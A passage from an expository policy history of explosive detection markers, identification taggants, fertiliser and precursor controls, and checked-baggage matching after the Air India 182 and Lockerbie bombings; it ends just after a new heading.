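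It is much harder to tell whether the parties comply. In 2021 the expert commission proposed a survey of how far the parties had implemented the treaty and how well their equipment detected unmarked explosives. The answers were so poor that the commission could draw no meaningful conclusions. When Andorra joined, it said it lacked the means to control imported explosives effectively and promised to buy only from other parties. This is sensible for a small state, but it depends entirely on the exporting countries' controls.

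By December 2026 the fifteen-year deadline for loose military stocks had passed for all but ten parties. There is no public count of how much explosive the parties destroyed, used or marked. Explosive in exempt weapons may legally remain unmarked, as may any explosive made in a country outside the treaty. Unmarked explosive was already a large problem before the convention. On the day of the Lockerbie bombing, British police found about 48 kilograms of Semtex in a London flat, enough for more than a hundred charges of the size used on flight 103.

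### Whether marking has stopped an attack

There is no publicly documented case of a detection marker leading anyone to a bomb. The evidence that markers work comes from laboratory and suitcase tests, which show that detectors can find marked explosive. Police and airports may have found bombs this way and kept it secret, and some bombers may have avoided marked explosive for fear of detection, but neither possibility is evidence of success.

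The main objection to relying on markers is that a bomber can use unmarked explosives, such as old stocks, explosives from a country outside the treaty or a homemade mixture. The National Research Council warned in 1998 that some unmarked explosives would always be available. A bag with no detectable marker may therefore still contain a bomb, so airports still need equipment that detects the explosive itself, and markers add less once they have it. In 2020 the ICAO Council cited advances in detecting unmarked plastic explosives as a reason to reconsider the expert commission's work.

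Markers may still be useful where there is no expensive scanner. A police officer with a cheap portable detector can check an abandoned package, and vapour detection also works for explosives hidden on a person, where X-ray and nuclear scanning are harder to use. Marking costs only a few per cent of the price of C-4, so it could be worthwhile even if it very rarely exposed a bomb. However, the treaty's record does not show how often marking has helped.

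ICAO now gives the treaty little priority. In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, its Assembly urged states to join as a matter of urgency and asked for studies on marking other explosives. But in January 2026 the treaty was not among those ICAO was urging states to ratify. The expert commission, which should normally meet every year, did not meet in the decade before 2020. The Council has since said that its objectives "have already been achieved", which is reasonable if the commission's task was to choose workable markers.

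The commission said in 2021 that ICAO needed to consider the threat to aviation from a wider range of explosives. Piera Valdés sets out three ways to end or redefine the commission's role, or to widen the treaty: a decision by the Council, a conference of the parties, or ICAO's full treaty-making procedure. He takes no final position but regrets the lack of an amendment clause, which makes any change to the treaty's main provisions slower and more expensive.

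## Proposals to tag gunpowder and commercial explosives

The markers in the 1991 treaty are meant to help screeners find a bomb before it explodes. In the 1970s, American officials also worked on identification taggants, which investigators would use after an explosion to trace the explosive to its buyer. Switzerland has required these taggants in blasting explosives since 1980, but the United States tested them and stopped. When Congress returned to the idea after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, it left out gunpowder, the most common filling in American homemade bombs.

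### From a plastic particle to a list of buyers

The best-tested taggant is a plastic chip, developed in the 1970s and made by the American company 3M. The smaller of two common sizes is 0.18 millimetres across. The order of its coloured layers forms a code, and it has one magnetic layer and one that glows under ultraviolet light. At the usual American dose, a manufacturer mixes a pound of chips, about 15 million of them, into each ton of explosive. Tracing then takes four steps:

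1. The factory gives each batch its own code and records the product and date of manufacture.
2. The factory, distributors and shops record who bought explosive from that batch.
3. After a bombing, investigators collect debris, separate the chips with a magnet and read the code under a microscope.
4. The factory matches the code to a batch, and police follow the sales records to the last legal buyers.

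This produces a list of names, which may not include the bomber if he stole the explosive or got it from someone else.

American makers of high explosives already had most of the necessary records. Since 1971 they have had to mark each cartridge with the place, date and shift of manufacture, and they and their distributors must record sales. But the explosion usually destroys the marked wrapper, so the taggant would carry the same information inside the explosive.

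In the 1990s, federal law required no record of retail sales of smokeless powder, or of black powder in quantities below 50 pounds. In *Identification*, a chapter of its 1998 study of powders, the National Research Council rated the chance of finding the last legal buyer as low with taggants alone, moderate with sales records alone and high with both. Without records, a taggant's code could still link two bombings or, if police already had a suspect, match a bomb to powder in the suspect's garage.

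### The American trial and the 1980 assessment

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) ran a trial from 1977 to 1979. Four manufacturers (Atlas, DuPont, Hercules and Independent) added 3M's chips to dynamite, water gels and similar products, which miners and blasters used as normal. The National Research Council's *History of Taggant Research and Use* puts the total at 6.4 million pounds, while ATF's 1997 *Progress Report* gives 7.5 million.

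In May 1979 a bomb containing some of this explosive killed Nathan Allen in his truck in Baltimore as he left work at a steel factory. According to ScienceBlogs' *how steganography solved a murder case* (2018), taggant chips in the debris came from a DuPont water gel made in December 1978 and led police to the victim's uncle, James McFillin. In ATF's account, however, investigators already had a suspect when the trace showed that he had bought the same type of explosive from a dealer in West Virginia.

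A jury convicted McFillin on 17 December 1979 (Kaufman, 1980, *United States v. McFillin*). The chief federal prosecutor wrote that the case "succeeded largely because of the discovery of taggants at the crime scene", but the National Research Council noted in 1998 that people still disputed how much the taggants had contributed.

The manufacturers withdrew from the trial, citing tests that suggested taggants might make some explosives unstable. They also pointed to a July 1979 explosion at an Arkansas plant owned by another company, Goex, which blamed taggants in material it was reprocessing. Nobody established the cause, and the parties settled the resulting lawsuit.

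The Senate was then considering a bill to require both markers and identification taggants in all commercial explosives and gunpowder. It asked for advice from Congress's research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, which published *Taggants in Explosives* (1980) in response. Tests had found no incompatibility between the 3M chip and dynamite, water gels or black powder. But the chip reacted with one smokeless powder, Herco, and with Composition B, a high explosive used in boosters (small charges that set off less sensitive explosives).

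Supporters of tagging complained that the tests were unrealistic. Some used temperatures of 80 to 120°C and mixtures that were 50 per cent taggant, a thousand times the usual dose of 0.05 per cent. The manufacturers reasonably replied that high doses and temperatures are a standard way to reveal in days a reaction that might otherwise take years, and that people keep gunpowder for decades.

The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a basic identification programme would cost $25 million a year, and that a stricter one, which also covered the cheap ammonium nitrate mixtures that mines use in bulk, would cost $215 million. It thought taggants would help to investigate almost all serious bombings with commercial explosives, though perhaps not those carried out by the most sophisticated terrorists. It warned that a programme that excluded gunpowder would be of limited use, since criminals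 could easily switch to pipe bombs. It offered Congress three options: pass a law that would take effect once testing succeeded, postpone the law but continue the research, or drop taggants and look for other ways to help the police.

In October 1980 a House subcommittee voted to bar ATF from spending money on tagging, including research, and Congress repeated the ban intermittently until 1993. The House Appropriations Committee said the technology was "not sufficiently advanced to warrant either implementation or further research and development". This was a fair reason to delay a legal requirement, but it was a poor reason to stop research because the main open question was whether taggants were safe in every product. In 1998 the lack of tests was still one of the main arguments against tagging.

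### The Swiss scheme and its results

Switzerland adopted new rules on explosives after terrorist attacks in the 1960s and 1970s and criticism that its explosives were too easy to obtain. Under the rules, which took effect in 1980, buyers must pass an examination and hold a licence, everyone must lock up their explosives, and manufacturers must tag explosives made for blasting. Military explosives, fertiliser and powder for shooting are exempt.

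In Switzerland, every product and batch at first had its own code, but factories kept mixing up the codes. After two years the authorities let each manufacturer use a single code on all its products for six months or until it had made a set tonnage, whichever came first. One code may so cover more than 50 products sold to as many as 300 distributors and users. Police can always trace a tagged explosive to its manufacturer, but often not to its last legal buyer.

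After a large bombing, forensic scientists vacuum the crater, sieve the debris and pull out the magnetic particles. They float the taggant chips in a salt solution and read them under a microscope. They require at least ten chips to conclude that the explosive was tagged.

The National Research Council reported these results for 1984 to 1994:

| | Bombings | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
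| Taggants found | 63 | 28 | 44% |
| No taggants found | 191 | 31 | 16% |
| Total | 254 | 59 | 23% |

Its own table gives 54 as the total solved, but the two rows add up to 59, the figure in ATF's 1998 report.

If police had solved the 63 tagged cases at the same rate as the others, they would have solved about 10 instead of 28. Taggants could therefore account for at most about 18 extra solved cases in a decade, and the true number is probably smaller for several reasons.

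The cases with tagged and untagged explosives involved different crimes. Tagged explosives were commercial products from a small, licensed market, so police could also investigate thefts, packaging and detonators. Many of the untagged explosives were fireworks mixtures or shooting powder, often set off in letterboxes and telephone booths, and police had fewer leads and less reason to pursue these cases. About 70 of the cases in the Swiss statistics were safe-breakings rather than attacks on people.

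How thoroughly the police investigated may also matter. Swiss scientists do not search for taggants in every case, so a bombing in which they found some is more likely to have been investigated thoroughly. Switzerland also introduced the licensing and storage rules together with the taggants, so nobody can separate their effects.

Swiss officials told ATF that taggants were not necessarily the reason for the better results. In 1996 they estimated that taggants had been part of the evidence in about 15 prosecutions since the law took effect. They valued taggants for identifying stolen explosives and linking bombings by the same person, and they believed that the law as a whole had greatly deterred theft and misuse.

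### The 1996 Act and the exclusion of gunpowder

The Oklahoma City bomb used fertiliser, but Congress responded with measures on explosives more generally. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, signed on 24 April 1996, ordered the Treasury to study taggants and markers, how to make common chemicals unusable in bombs, controls on those chemicals, and state licensing of explosives. The study excluded black and smokeless powder. If it supported tagging, the Treasury could propose rules to require it.

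On 30 September 1996 Congress ordered a separate study of powders. The National Research Council's *Black and Smokeless Powders* (1998) calls the order a 1997 amendment, presumably because it was part of the budget law for fiscal year 1997.

The arguments had changed little since 1979, when manufacturers told the Senate that tagging was premature, possibly unsafe, very expensive and of little use to police. Law enforcement agencies generally supported tagging. In 1998 analysts at the FBI and ATF still believed that taggants would help them identify powders missing from their reference collections.

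Tagging gunpowder would have affected far more people than tagging blasting explosives. An association of arms and ammunition makers told a House committee in 1995 that about 3.5 million Americans bought powder each year for sport. Many load their own cartridges, which can halve the cost of ammunition and gives them precise control over how it performs. They would notice an additive that changed how the powder burned. Keeping sales records would also mean registering millions of lawful purchases, which the National Research Council recognised as a privacy issue.

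### What the National Research Council recommended

In its study of powders, the National Research Council counted about 300 "significant" bombings a year with black or smokeless powder. It defined these as bombings that killed or injured someone or did at least $1,000 of damage, and failed attacks that could have done so. They caused about 10 deaths, 100 injuries and $1 million of damage a year. About six of the dead and 24 of the injured were people who built or delivered the bombs. Only one or two incidents a year were terrorism.

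The council advised against detection markers, mainly because more than 90 per cent of the deaths and 80 per cent of the injuries happened in places without security screening, where markers would go undetected. Where there is screening, X-ray machines can usually show the thick container that a powder bomb needs, and dogs can smell the powder. DMNB, the usual marker for plastic explosive, is moderately toxic and might also evaporate from powder stored for decades.

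The lack of screening is an argument for identification taggants, since police who cannot find a bomb in advance depend on evidence afterwards. The council accepted this argument but still advised against requiring taggants. Unburned smokeless powder almost always survives a pipe bomb, and investigators can often identify the manufacturer from its shape and chemistry without taggants. Tracing the buyer would require a new system of sales records. Factories also reprocess leftover powder, which would mix old codes with new ones. Nobody had fully tested any taggant in all types of powder.

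The council set the same three conditions for markers and taggants:

- Powder bombings must be frequent and severe enough to justify the measure.
- Tests must show that the additive is safe and effective in both lawful and criminal use.
- The benefits to society must exceed the costs.

It recommended research in the meantime, so that a tested additive would be available if bombings increased. In that case, it said, policymakers should consider taggants, better sales records or both.

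The third condition is hard to apply because the council had no figures for how many powder bombings police already solved or what record-keeping would cost. It estimated that the taggants themselves would cost $0.05 to $0.50 per pound if the code changed no more than once a day. That would add 0.3 to 3 per cent to the price of a $15 can, and would total $300,000 to $3 million a year for 6 million pounds of powder. The case against tagging powder therefore depended mostly on processing and record-keeping costs, which nobody had measured.

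Cost was a stronger objection to tagging commercial explosives. The National Research Council's separate study of them estimated that taggants would cost $0.09 to $0.16 per pound of explosive. This would raise the price of a premium dynamite by 6 to 11 per cent and that of the ammonium nitrate mixtures used in mining by 60 to 109 per cent. Fewer than 250 million of the 5 billion pounds of explosive produced in the United States in 1995 could be set off by a detonator alone. Tagging only those would have cost at most about $40 million a year, while tagging the rest would have cost at least $400 million.

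Large ammonium nitrate bombs usually need a booster, so tagged boosters might have given police a lead at a fraction of the price. But nobody knew whether enough taggant chips from a small booster would survive in the debris of a bomb of a thousand pounds or more. The council advised against requiring taggants in commercial explosives for the time being, but said a tagging programme should follow if bombings with packaged high explosives increased and a suitable taggant passed its tests.

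### The case for tagging and developments since 1998

Swiss-style tagging attracted interest again in August 2006, after British police said they had stopped a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. The EU's justice commissioner, Franco Frattini, wanted tagging at the top of the agenda for a conference that November, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss explosives tracing attracts EU interest*. Taggants in commercial explosives would not, however, have helped to trace a homemade liquid. In 2018 ScienceBlogs reported that Switzerland was still the only country that required taggants.

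Supporters of tagging argue that bombings are unusually hard to solve and that even a small clue can matter. A code that narrows thousands of sales to three names may give police grounds for a search warrant, and they may then find wire, tape or timers that match the bomb. Taggants might also deter some bombers, although the National Research Council knew of no evidence that they do.

Critics reply that bombers would switch to untagged explosives. British officials saw little value in taggants against the Irish Republican Army, which made its large bombs from fertiliser and whose responsibility was rarely in doubt. But the Office of Technology Assessment roughly estimated that terrorists carried out only about 12 per cent of American bombings in the 1970s, while vandals, experimenters and mentally disturbed people carried out more than three-quarters. Police and terrorism experts told the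 agency that most bombers could evade taggants but would not bother. Explosives experts, however, tended to expect criminals to switch to untagged ammonium nitrate mixtures.

The case of the Unabomber, who attacked American targets with homemade bombs from 1978, supports both groups' arguments. His first seven bombs contained commercial smokeless powder, according to FBI information in the National Research Council's study, so taggants might have linked some of the bombs or helped police trace the powder. After 1982 he mixed his own explosives, which no taggant programme would have covered.

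## Restrictions on fertiliser and other chemicals used in homemade bombs

A bomber who mixes his own explosive, as the Unabomber eventually did, does not buy the gunpowder or blasting explosives that taggants were meant to trace. Governments can then only try to control the ingredients, called precursors, which are chemicals that also have ordinary uses. The best known is ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser and the main component of the truck bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City on 19 April 1995.

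### Why ingredients are harder to control than explosives

Plastic explosive comes from a limited number of factories and goes mostly to armed forces, police and specialised companies. Farms use enormous quantities of ammonium nitrate, mines use it for blasting, and many other precursors are household products. The European Commission found that this made their supply chain much larger than the one for chemicals used in illegal drugs, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2017), an American study that compares several countries' rules. Officials struggled to reach every shop, and shops with high staff turnover had to keep teaching new employees which products to watch. Customs officers could spot a load of fertiliser more easily than a small parcel bought online.

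Bombers can also switch ingredients. In 1998 the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, concluded that controlling every possible precursor was not feasible. It shortlisted nine chemicals that were available in bulk, essential to an explosive that bombers used or might use, and hard to replace. It left out two others because limits on the listed chemicals would be enough to control them. The council expected the list to change as bombers changed their methods.

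The council found no practical way to make ammonium nitrate useless to bombers but still good for crops, which would have let governments regulate factories rather than farmers. After the Oklahoma City bombing, Congress considered an additive that an inventor had patented in 1968, but tests under more realistic conditions showed that the treated fertiliser could still explode. In Northern Ireland, manufacturers diluted the fertiliser with limestone, but bombers found ways round that. Larger amounts of additive might have worked better but would have cost more and made the product a worse fertiliser.

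The council recommended more research but did not recommend a requirement to treat bulk fertiliser. In 2013 Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, announced a fertiliser blend it said was useless for bombs, and left the formula unpatented so that any manufacturer could use it. Governments still rely mainly on controlling who can buy the chemicals.

| Place | Attacks behind the rules | Main rules | Latest position |
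|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland | The IRA bombing campaign of the early 1970s | Licences for a fertiliser and a weedkiller from June 1972 | In force in a 2014 version, which the government decided in November 2025 to extend |
| Australia | The Bali bombings of October 2002 | Licences for concentrated ammonium nitrate, agreed in June 2004 | In force through state and territory laws |
| European Union | No single attack in 2013; Paris, Brussels and others before the 2019 revision | Limits on sales to the public, and reports of suspicious purchases | In force; the Commission is preparing another revision |
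| United States | Oklahoma City for fertiliser; fear of attacks on chemical plants after September 11 | A 2007 law on fertiliser sales and a 2007 plant-security programme | Fertiliser rule unfinished; plant programme lapsed in July 2023 |

### Northern Ireland

The Provisional IRA's bombs at first contained mainly gelignite, a commercial blasting explosive. After the government tightened controls on gelignite and the army tried to stop people bringing it in from the Republic of Ireland, the IRA turned increasingly to ammonium nitrate and sodium chlorate, a weedkiller. In June 1972 the minister Lord Windlesham told Parliament that the two made up more than two-thirds of the roughly 20,000 pounds of explosive that terrorists had used in Northern Ireland that year (Hansard, 1972). This is unusually direct evidence of substitution, because the minister presented the shift as a consequence of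 his government's controls.

The existing law did not cover either product because it defined an explosive as something made or used to produce an explosion, and fertiliser manufacturers had no such purpose. A new order therefore let ministers control any substance that could serve as an explosive and that terrorists seemed likely to use. From 1 June 1972, nobody could make, sell or buy the two products without a licence. Farmers and shops had until the end of the month to use up or hand over their stocks.

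Members of Parliament supported the order but expected little from it. Several pointed out that the IRA could get the same products from Great Britain or the Republic, and others asked who would compensate farmers for a substitute fertiliser that cost about £2 a ton more. Enoch Powell called the order "pathetic", arguing that bombers would stop only when they no longer expected violence to succeed. Hansard records that even David Howell, the minister who proposed the order, warned that terrorists might switch to other substances.

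The Republic answered part of the objection about the border on 10 August, when the Irish Statute Book's *Explosives (Ammonium Nitrate and Sodium Chlorate) Order, 1972* (1972) declared the same two substances to be explosives. In September the *Explosives (No. 2) Regulations (Northern Ireland) 1972* (1972) brought an industrial chemical under control, less than four months after the first two products were controlled. The timing fits Howell's warning, though it does not prove that bombers had switched again.

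The IRA continued to make large bombs from fertiliser for more than two decades, so the licences did not deny it the material, though they may have made each bomb harder to prepare. Officials also had to keep amending the rules. The original limit applied to a fertiliser as a whole, so it allowed some blends that contained highly concentrated granules. The *Explosives (Amendment) Regulations (Northern Ireland) 1996* (1996) applied the limit to each type of granule from that December.

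Northern Ireland now has two tiers of licence. Both businesses and the public need a licence for ammonium nitrate and other Tier 1 substances, while Tier 2 restricts only the public. After bombings at the Manchester Arena and Parsons Green in 2017, the British government reviewed the law and tightened it in Great Britain in 2023. It plans to align Northern Ireland's rules with Great Britain's by adding three chemicals to Tier 2 and requiring businesses to report thefts of a fourth. The Northern Ireland Office's *Amendments to the Control of Explosives Precursors etc. Regulations (Northern Ireland) 2014* (2025) records nine responses to the proposal and no objections.

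### Australia

Australia's federal, state and territory leaders ordered a review of hazardous materials, including ammonium nitrate, two months after the Bali bombings killed 88 Australians. On 25 June 2004 they agreed on a national licensing system. Each state and territory then passed its own legislation, according to *Ammonium Nitrate Guidance Note No. 2* from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum.

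Australia's ammonium nitrate licences cover every stage from import and manufacture to storage, transport and use. Companies that store or move more than small amounts need background checks, locked storage, detailed records and a security plan. These requirements are heavy for a fertiliser, but they fall mostly on the mining industry, which already has to handle explosives securely. Mining uses 95 per cent of Australia's ammonium nitrate as an explosive, according to SafeWork SA, South Australia's safety regulator. The same rule would be much harder to introduce in a country where thousands of farms depend on the product.

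For other precursors, Australia introduced a voluntary code in July 2013. It covers 15 high-priority chemicals out of 96 that officials had identified as a concern, and asks businesses to check customers, keep stock records and report suspicious behaviour. The National Academies could not tell whether the code had helped, because Australia passed several counter-terrorism laws at about the same time.

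### The European Union

In 2008, three years after homemade bombs killed 52 people in London, the EU adopted an action plan on the security of explosives. A binding regulation followed in 2013, and its restrictions applied from September 2014. It divided precursors into two groups:

- **Restricted chemicals.** Members of the public could not buy or possess any of seven chemicals above set concentrations unless their country had chosen to license or register them.
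- **Reportable chemicals.** Anyone could still buy these, but sellers had to report suspicious purchases, as they did for restricted chemicals.

Countries applied the rules very differently. Some granted licences by default, while others refused them unless the applicant gave a specific reason. The National Academies found no case of one country recognising another's licences. Shops also struggled to tell professional customers from hobbyists because the regulation had no test for who counted as a professional.

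According to the European Commission, terrorists used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, in Brussels in 2016, at the Manchester Arena and Parsons Green in Britain in 2017, and in Lyon in 2019. All of these attacks came after the restrictions had begun to apply. The EU adopted a stricter regulation in 2019, which took effect on 1 February 2021 (EU Monitor, *Regulation 2019/1148*, 2019).

Under the EU's 2019 rules, a hobbyist must show a licence and proof of identity each time they buy a restricted chemical, and cannot buy it in a country that issues no licences. A company that needs the same chemical for its work does not need an EU licence, but the seller must ask who the customer is and how they will use the chemical, and must keep the answers for 18 months.

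Sellers may refuse to serve a customer whose behaviour seems suspicious. They must report the purchase or attempted purchase within 24 hours to a national contact point that is open day and night, according to the European Parliament. Online marketplaces must also detect and report suspicious purchases. Detection in shops depends largely on the judgement of staff, who may not know that a customer has also visited other shops.

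According to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, the Commission has since begun work on another revision to correct shortcomings in the current rules, and consulted the public from March to June 2025.

### The United States

In 1998 the National Research Council proposed controls that would tighten as the threat grew. It wanted shops to sell packaged ammonium nitrate fertiliser only in a form that could not detonate, or to check buyers' identity and keep records. It recommended licensing sellers and requiring permits for buyers of bulk fertiliser only under a "greatly increased" threat. Northern Ireland and Australia both made licences a routine requirement.

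On 26 December 2007, more than twelve years after the Oklahoma City bombing, President George W. Bush signed a law on ammonium nitrate sales. It gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to propose a detailed rule and a year to finish it, according to PolicyRisk's *Deadlines for Regulations*. The department took more than three and a half years to propose the rule. Its proposal, *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011), would have required buyers and sellers to register with the government, which would screen them for links to terrorism. Sellers would also have had to check identities and keep records for two years.

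The rule has never taken effect. In February 2024 the department still listed it as a proposal, and in September 2025 the government moved it to "long-term actions" in its regulatory agenda, available from GovInfo. The Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* explains that agencies use this category for rules on which they expect no action within a year. In April 2026 the statute still contained the expired deadlines. The sales controls still have no force because the law's main prohibitions begin only six months after the department issues a final rule.

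The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme, also created in 2007, made much more progress. It aimed to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals from the facilities that held them or releasing them into nearby towns. By 2023 the government had designated about 3,200 of some 45,000 facilities as high-risk. Each had to write a security plan meeting 18 standards, on matters such as fences, access and cyber security, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. The programme also continuously checked about 500,000 workers and visitors against the terrorist watchlist, for roughly a dollar per person a year.

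Congress had set an expiry date for the programme and extended it four times. In July 2023 the House passed another extension, but the Senate left for its summer recess without voting on it, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. The authority lapsed, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, could no longer inspect plants or make them carry out their plans.

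The programme had not returned by September 2026, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reviewed the consequences in *Chemical Security*. CISA still offers voluntary advice, but the staff available for chemical security fell from 214 in 2024 to 52 in 2025. Officials and companies told the auditors that the greatest loss was the watchlist check, which companies cannot do themselves because the government keeps the list secret. GAO recommended a voluntary replacement. CISA disagreed, after officials had raised concerns about privacy, resources and how many facilities might want to join.

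### Whether the controls have stopped attacks

Some plots failed because someone reported a chemical. In February 2004, staff at a London storage depot told police about a large amount of ammonium nitrate fertiliser in a customer's unit. Police secretly replaced it with a harmless substance, and in 2007 a court convicted five men of plotting to bomb targets in Britain. In 2011, an American chemical supplier told the FBI about a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas, who later received a life sentence for attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction. Both reports came before the EU required sellers to report their suspicions. The cases show that alert staff can stop a plot, but not how much a legal duty to report adds.

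The evidence for the EU's rules is less specific. The Commission reported that fewer precursors were on sale because many shops and some manufacturers had dropped them. It also said that suppliers had reported no significant losses. Sellers reported more suspicious purchases, but probably because awareness had grown, so the increase doesn't show whether the number of plots rose or fell. Officials in Brussels told the National Academies that some countries had foiled possible attacks and that the regulation had helped, but the published account includes no specific cases.

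The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) warns that restricting precursors cannot end the threat while people can still get commercial explosives and gunpowder. The markers required by the 1991 treaty on plastic explosives would not have helped detect the homemade explosives used in Brussels and Manchester, or those in the 2006 plot to bomb airliners with liquids. Marking may have encouraged terrorists to move away from military explosives, but homemade ones were attractive anyway because their ingredients were legal and easy to find.

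### Why there is no worldwide treaty

The 1988 UN convention on drug trafficking requires its parties to monitor trade in listed chemicals used to make drugs, and the National Research Council considered these controls perhaps the most relevant model for explosives. But far fewer people and businesses handle drug precursors than bomb ingredients. A similar treaty on bomb ingredients would depend on each country's ability to supervise fertiliser dealers, garden shops and websites, and many governments could not do that well.

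Negotiators also had no simple technical rule to adopt. The 1991 treaty could require factories to add a tested marker that raised the price of plastic explosive by a few per cent. For ammonium nitrate, the remaining options were bans, licences and record-keeping, whose cost depends on how a country farms and mines. Australia could license nearly everyone who used the product, while American officials had to consider a much larger agricultural market. ICAO could not easily have led the negotiations either, since most large fertiliser bombs were used against buildings and streets.

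The EU had a stronger reason to act together, and the power to do so. Goods cross its internal borders freely, so a bomber refused a chemical in one country can buy it in another. EU regulations bind every member state without each parliament having to ratify them.

Other countries have mostly cooperated by sharing information about shipments. In November 2010 the World Customs Organization, Interpol, the UN drugs office and American customs investigators started Programme Global Shield, a six-month trial that became permanent. Customs services send monthly reports on trade in 14 chemicals and warn one another about suspicious loads. The programme does not require farmers to have a licence or governments to change their laws on sales.

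Officers in the programme seized between 40 and 100 tons of precursors a year from 2011 to 2014. In 2015 they seized about 544 tons, mostly fertiliser and largely because of sustained operations on the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan. The National Academies give no estimate of how much got through, so the increase could reflect better policing, more smuggling or both. Customs checks also do not stop bombers who buy their ingredients domestically.

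## Matching and screening checked baggage after Air India 182 and Pan Am 103

A bomber who obtains explosives despite the controls on them still has to get the bomb onto an aircraft. The searches that US airlines introduced in 1973 covered passengers and their hand luggage, but not checked bags. Airlines now protect the hold in two main ways. They match bags to passengers, so that a checked bag does not fly unless its owner has boarded or the bag has passed extra checks. They also screen the bags themselves, usually by machine.

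### The suitcase on Air India 182

On 22 June 1985 a man calling himself M. Singh checked in at Vancouver for a Canadian Pacific flight to Toronto. He was only on the waiting list for the connecting Air India flight to Delhi. According to *Lessons to be learned*, Rae's 2005 review for the Canadian government, airlines did not normally send a bag through to a flight on which its owner had no confirmed seat, but the agent gave way when M. Singh insisted. His suitcase contained a bomb, and he never boarded.

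Canadian Pacific did not count the passengers on board or match them to their bags. Canadian regulations barred unauthorised baggage from aircraft, but a bag counted as authorised once the airline had accepted it, even if its owner did not fly.

Air India took extra precautions in Toronto because Sikh extremists had threatened it. It normally X-rayed every checked bag, but the machine broke down that afternoon with a quarter to a half of the bags still unscreened. Staff checked the rest with a hand-held vapour detector that police specialists had judged ineffective five months earlier. Nobody knows whether they X-rayed M. Singh's suitcase or checked it with the detector. They opened no bags, although Air India had ordered manual searches that month, and the police force's bomb-detection dogs were all away on a training course in Vancouver (MacCharles, 2010, *Airlines still 'vulnerable to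 attack'*).

The bomb exploded off the Irish coast early on 23 June and killed all 329 people on board. Another suitcase from Vancouver, whose owner had also not boarded, had exploded about an hour earlier at Tokyo's Narita airport. It killed two baggage handlers who were moving it to a different Air India flight.

John Major, the retired judge who led Canada's public inquiry, concluded in 2010 that matching bags to passengers at each step would have prevented the bombing of Air India 182. That seems right, since a check in Vancouver would have exposed both suitcases before they left. The government also had less excuse than it had long claimed. Extracts from Major's findings in the magazine Outlook India show that officials already considered sabotage a greater danger than hijacking and knew of better rules for transferred bags and for passengers who failed to appear. On 1 June 1985, Air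 India had warned of time bombs in checked baggage, but the police never passed the warning to the intelligence service.

On the day of the Air India 182 bombing, Canada ordered airlines to search or X-ray all checked bags on international flights. It then became the first ICAO member to require airlines to match bags to passengers on those flights, and later extended the rule to domestic ones. ICAO adopted matching as an international standard in December 1987, but still allowed an unaccompanied bag to fly if it had been X-rayed.

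### How an airline matches bags

Suppose 180 people check in for a flight and one of them does not board.

1. **Check-in record.** The airline gives each bag a numbered tag and stores the number with the passenger's name.
2. **Boarding record.** Staff at the gate register each passenger who gets on.
3. **Reconciliation.** Before departure, staff compare the two records. They find that 179 people have boarded and that the missing passenger checked in one bag. They also look for any bag in the hold that belongs to nobody on the passenger list.
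4. **Removal.** Handlers find the bag and take it off. Some rules let them put it back after a search.

Removing a bag causes most of the trouble, because the aircraft has to wait while someone looks for one suitcase among hundreds. Transfers between airlines, known as interline transfers, also complicate the earlier steps. At Frankfurt in 1988, Pan Am often had no record of an interline passenger or his bags until he reported to its desk, and by then the bags might already be on their way to the aircraft.

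### What went wrong at Frankfurt and Heathrow

American airlines at those two airports had to follow a stricter rule than ICAO's. After the hijacking of a TWA flight from Athens in 1985, the FAA told them to match every bag at high-risk airports and to open and search any that had no accompanying passenger, even if it had been X-rayed. The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990), which the White House set up after the Lockerbie bombing, investigated why Pan Am did not follow this rule.

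Pan Am bought X-ray machines for interline bags in 1987 to avoid delays. In March 1988 its head of security for Europe asked headquarters whether X-raying bags could replace matching them to passengers. Daniel Sonesen, a security manager in New York, replied that the FAA had accepted X-rays as an alternative to searching. He wrote "we go!!!!!" about cases where an interline passenger failed to appear and his bag was already in the hold.

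Sonesen testified that the FAA's security director, Raymond Salazar, had approved this at a meeting in October 1987. Salazar denied it, and the commission did not resolve the dispute. The evidence favours Salazar, at least on what he said at the meeting. Sonesen conceded that the discussion concerned ICAO's looser standard, and representatives of other airlines remembered no such exemption. Pan Am had nothing in writing from the FAA. But FAA inspectors visited the two airports three times between April and December 1988 without citing the airline for the practice, and one inspector knew about it.

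On 18 November the FAA warned airlines about the radio bomb that West German police had found. It said the device would be very hard to detect by X-ray and that airlines should apply matching "rigorously". Pan Am changed nothing for interline bags. The man who X-rayed them at Frankfurt on 21 December had trained for half a day with a colleague and a few hours with a supervisor. He listed thirteen items for flight 103, but the records account for only twelve, of which eleven belonged to passengers on board and one to a passenger who had taken an earlier flight. The commission could not establish whether the thirteenth held the bomb. The Scottish judges later concluded that the bomb had come through Frankfurt on a flight from Malta.

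At Heathrow, handlers moved the Frankfurt bags straight to the larger aircraft without counting them. The container they used already held interline bags from other flights and had stood open and unguarded for half an hour, which no FAA rule then prohibited. One passenger who had checked in simply missed the flight, and the duty manager let it leave with his luggage, again contrary to the rule.

By 31 December 1988, ten days after the Pan Am bombing, the FAA had tightened its rule to require airlines to match every bag, even those they had searched, but compliance took much longer. In May 1989 an inspector found Pan Am's security at Frankfurt "totally unsatisfactory". The airline corrected the faults only in September, within a week of a meeting between its chief executive and the new head of the FAA. Before the bombing, Pan Am's security chief in West Germany had written that management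 kept his staff to a minimum "for financial reasons".

### Bombers whom matching does not stop

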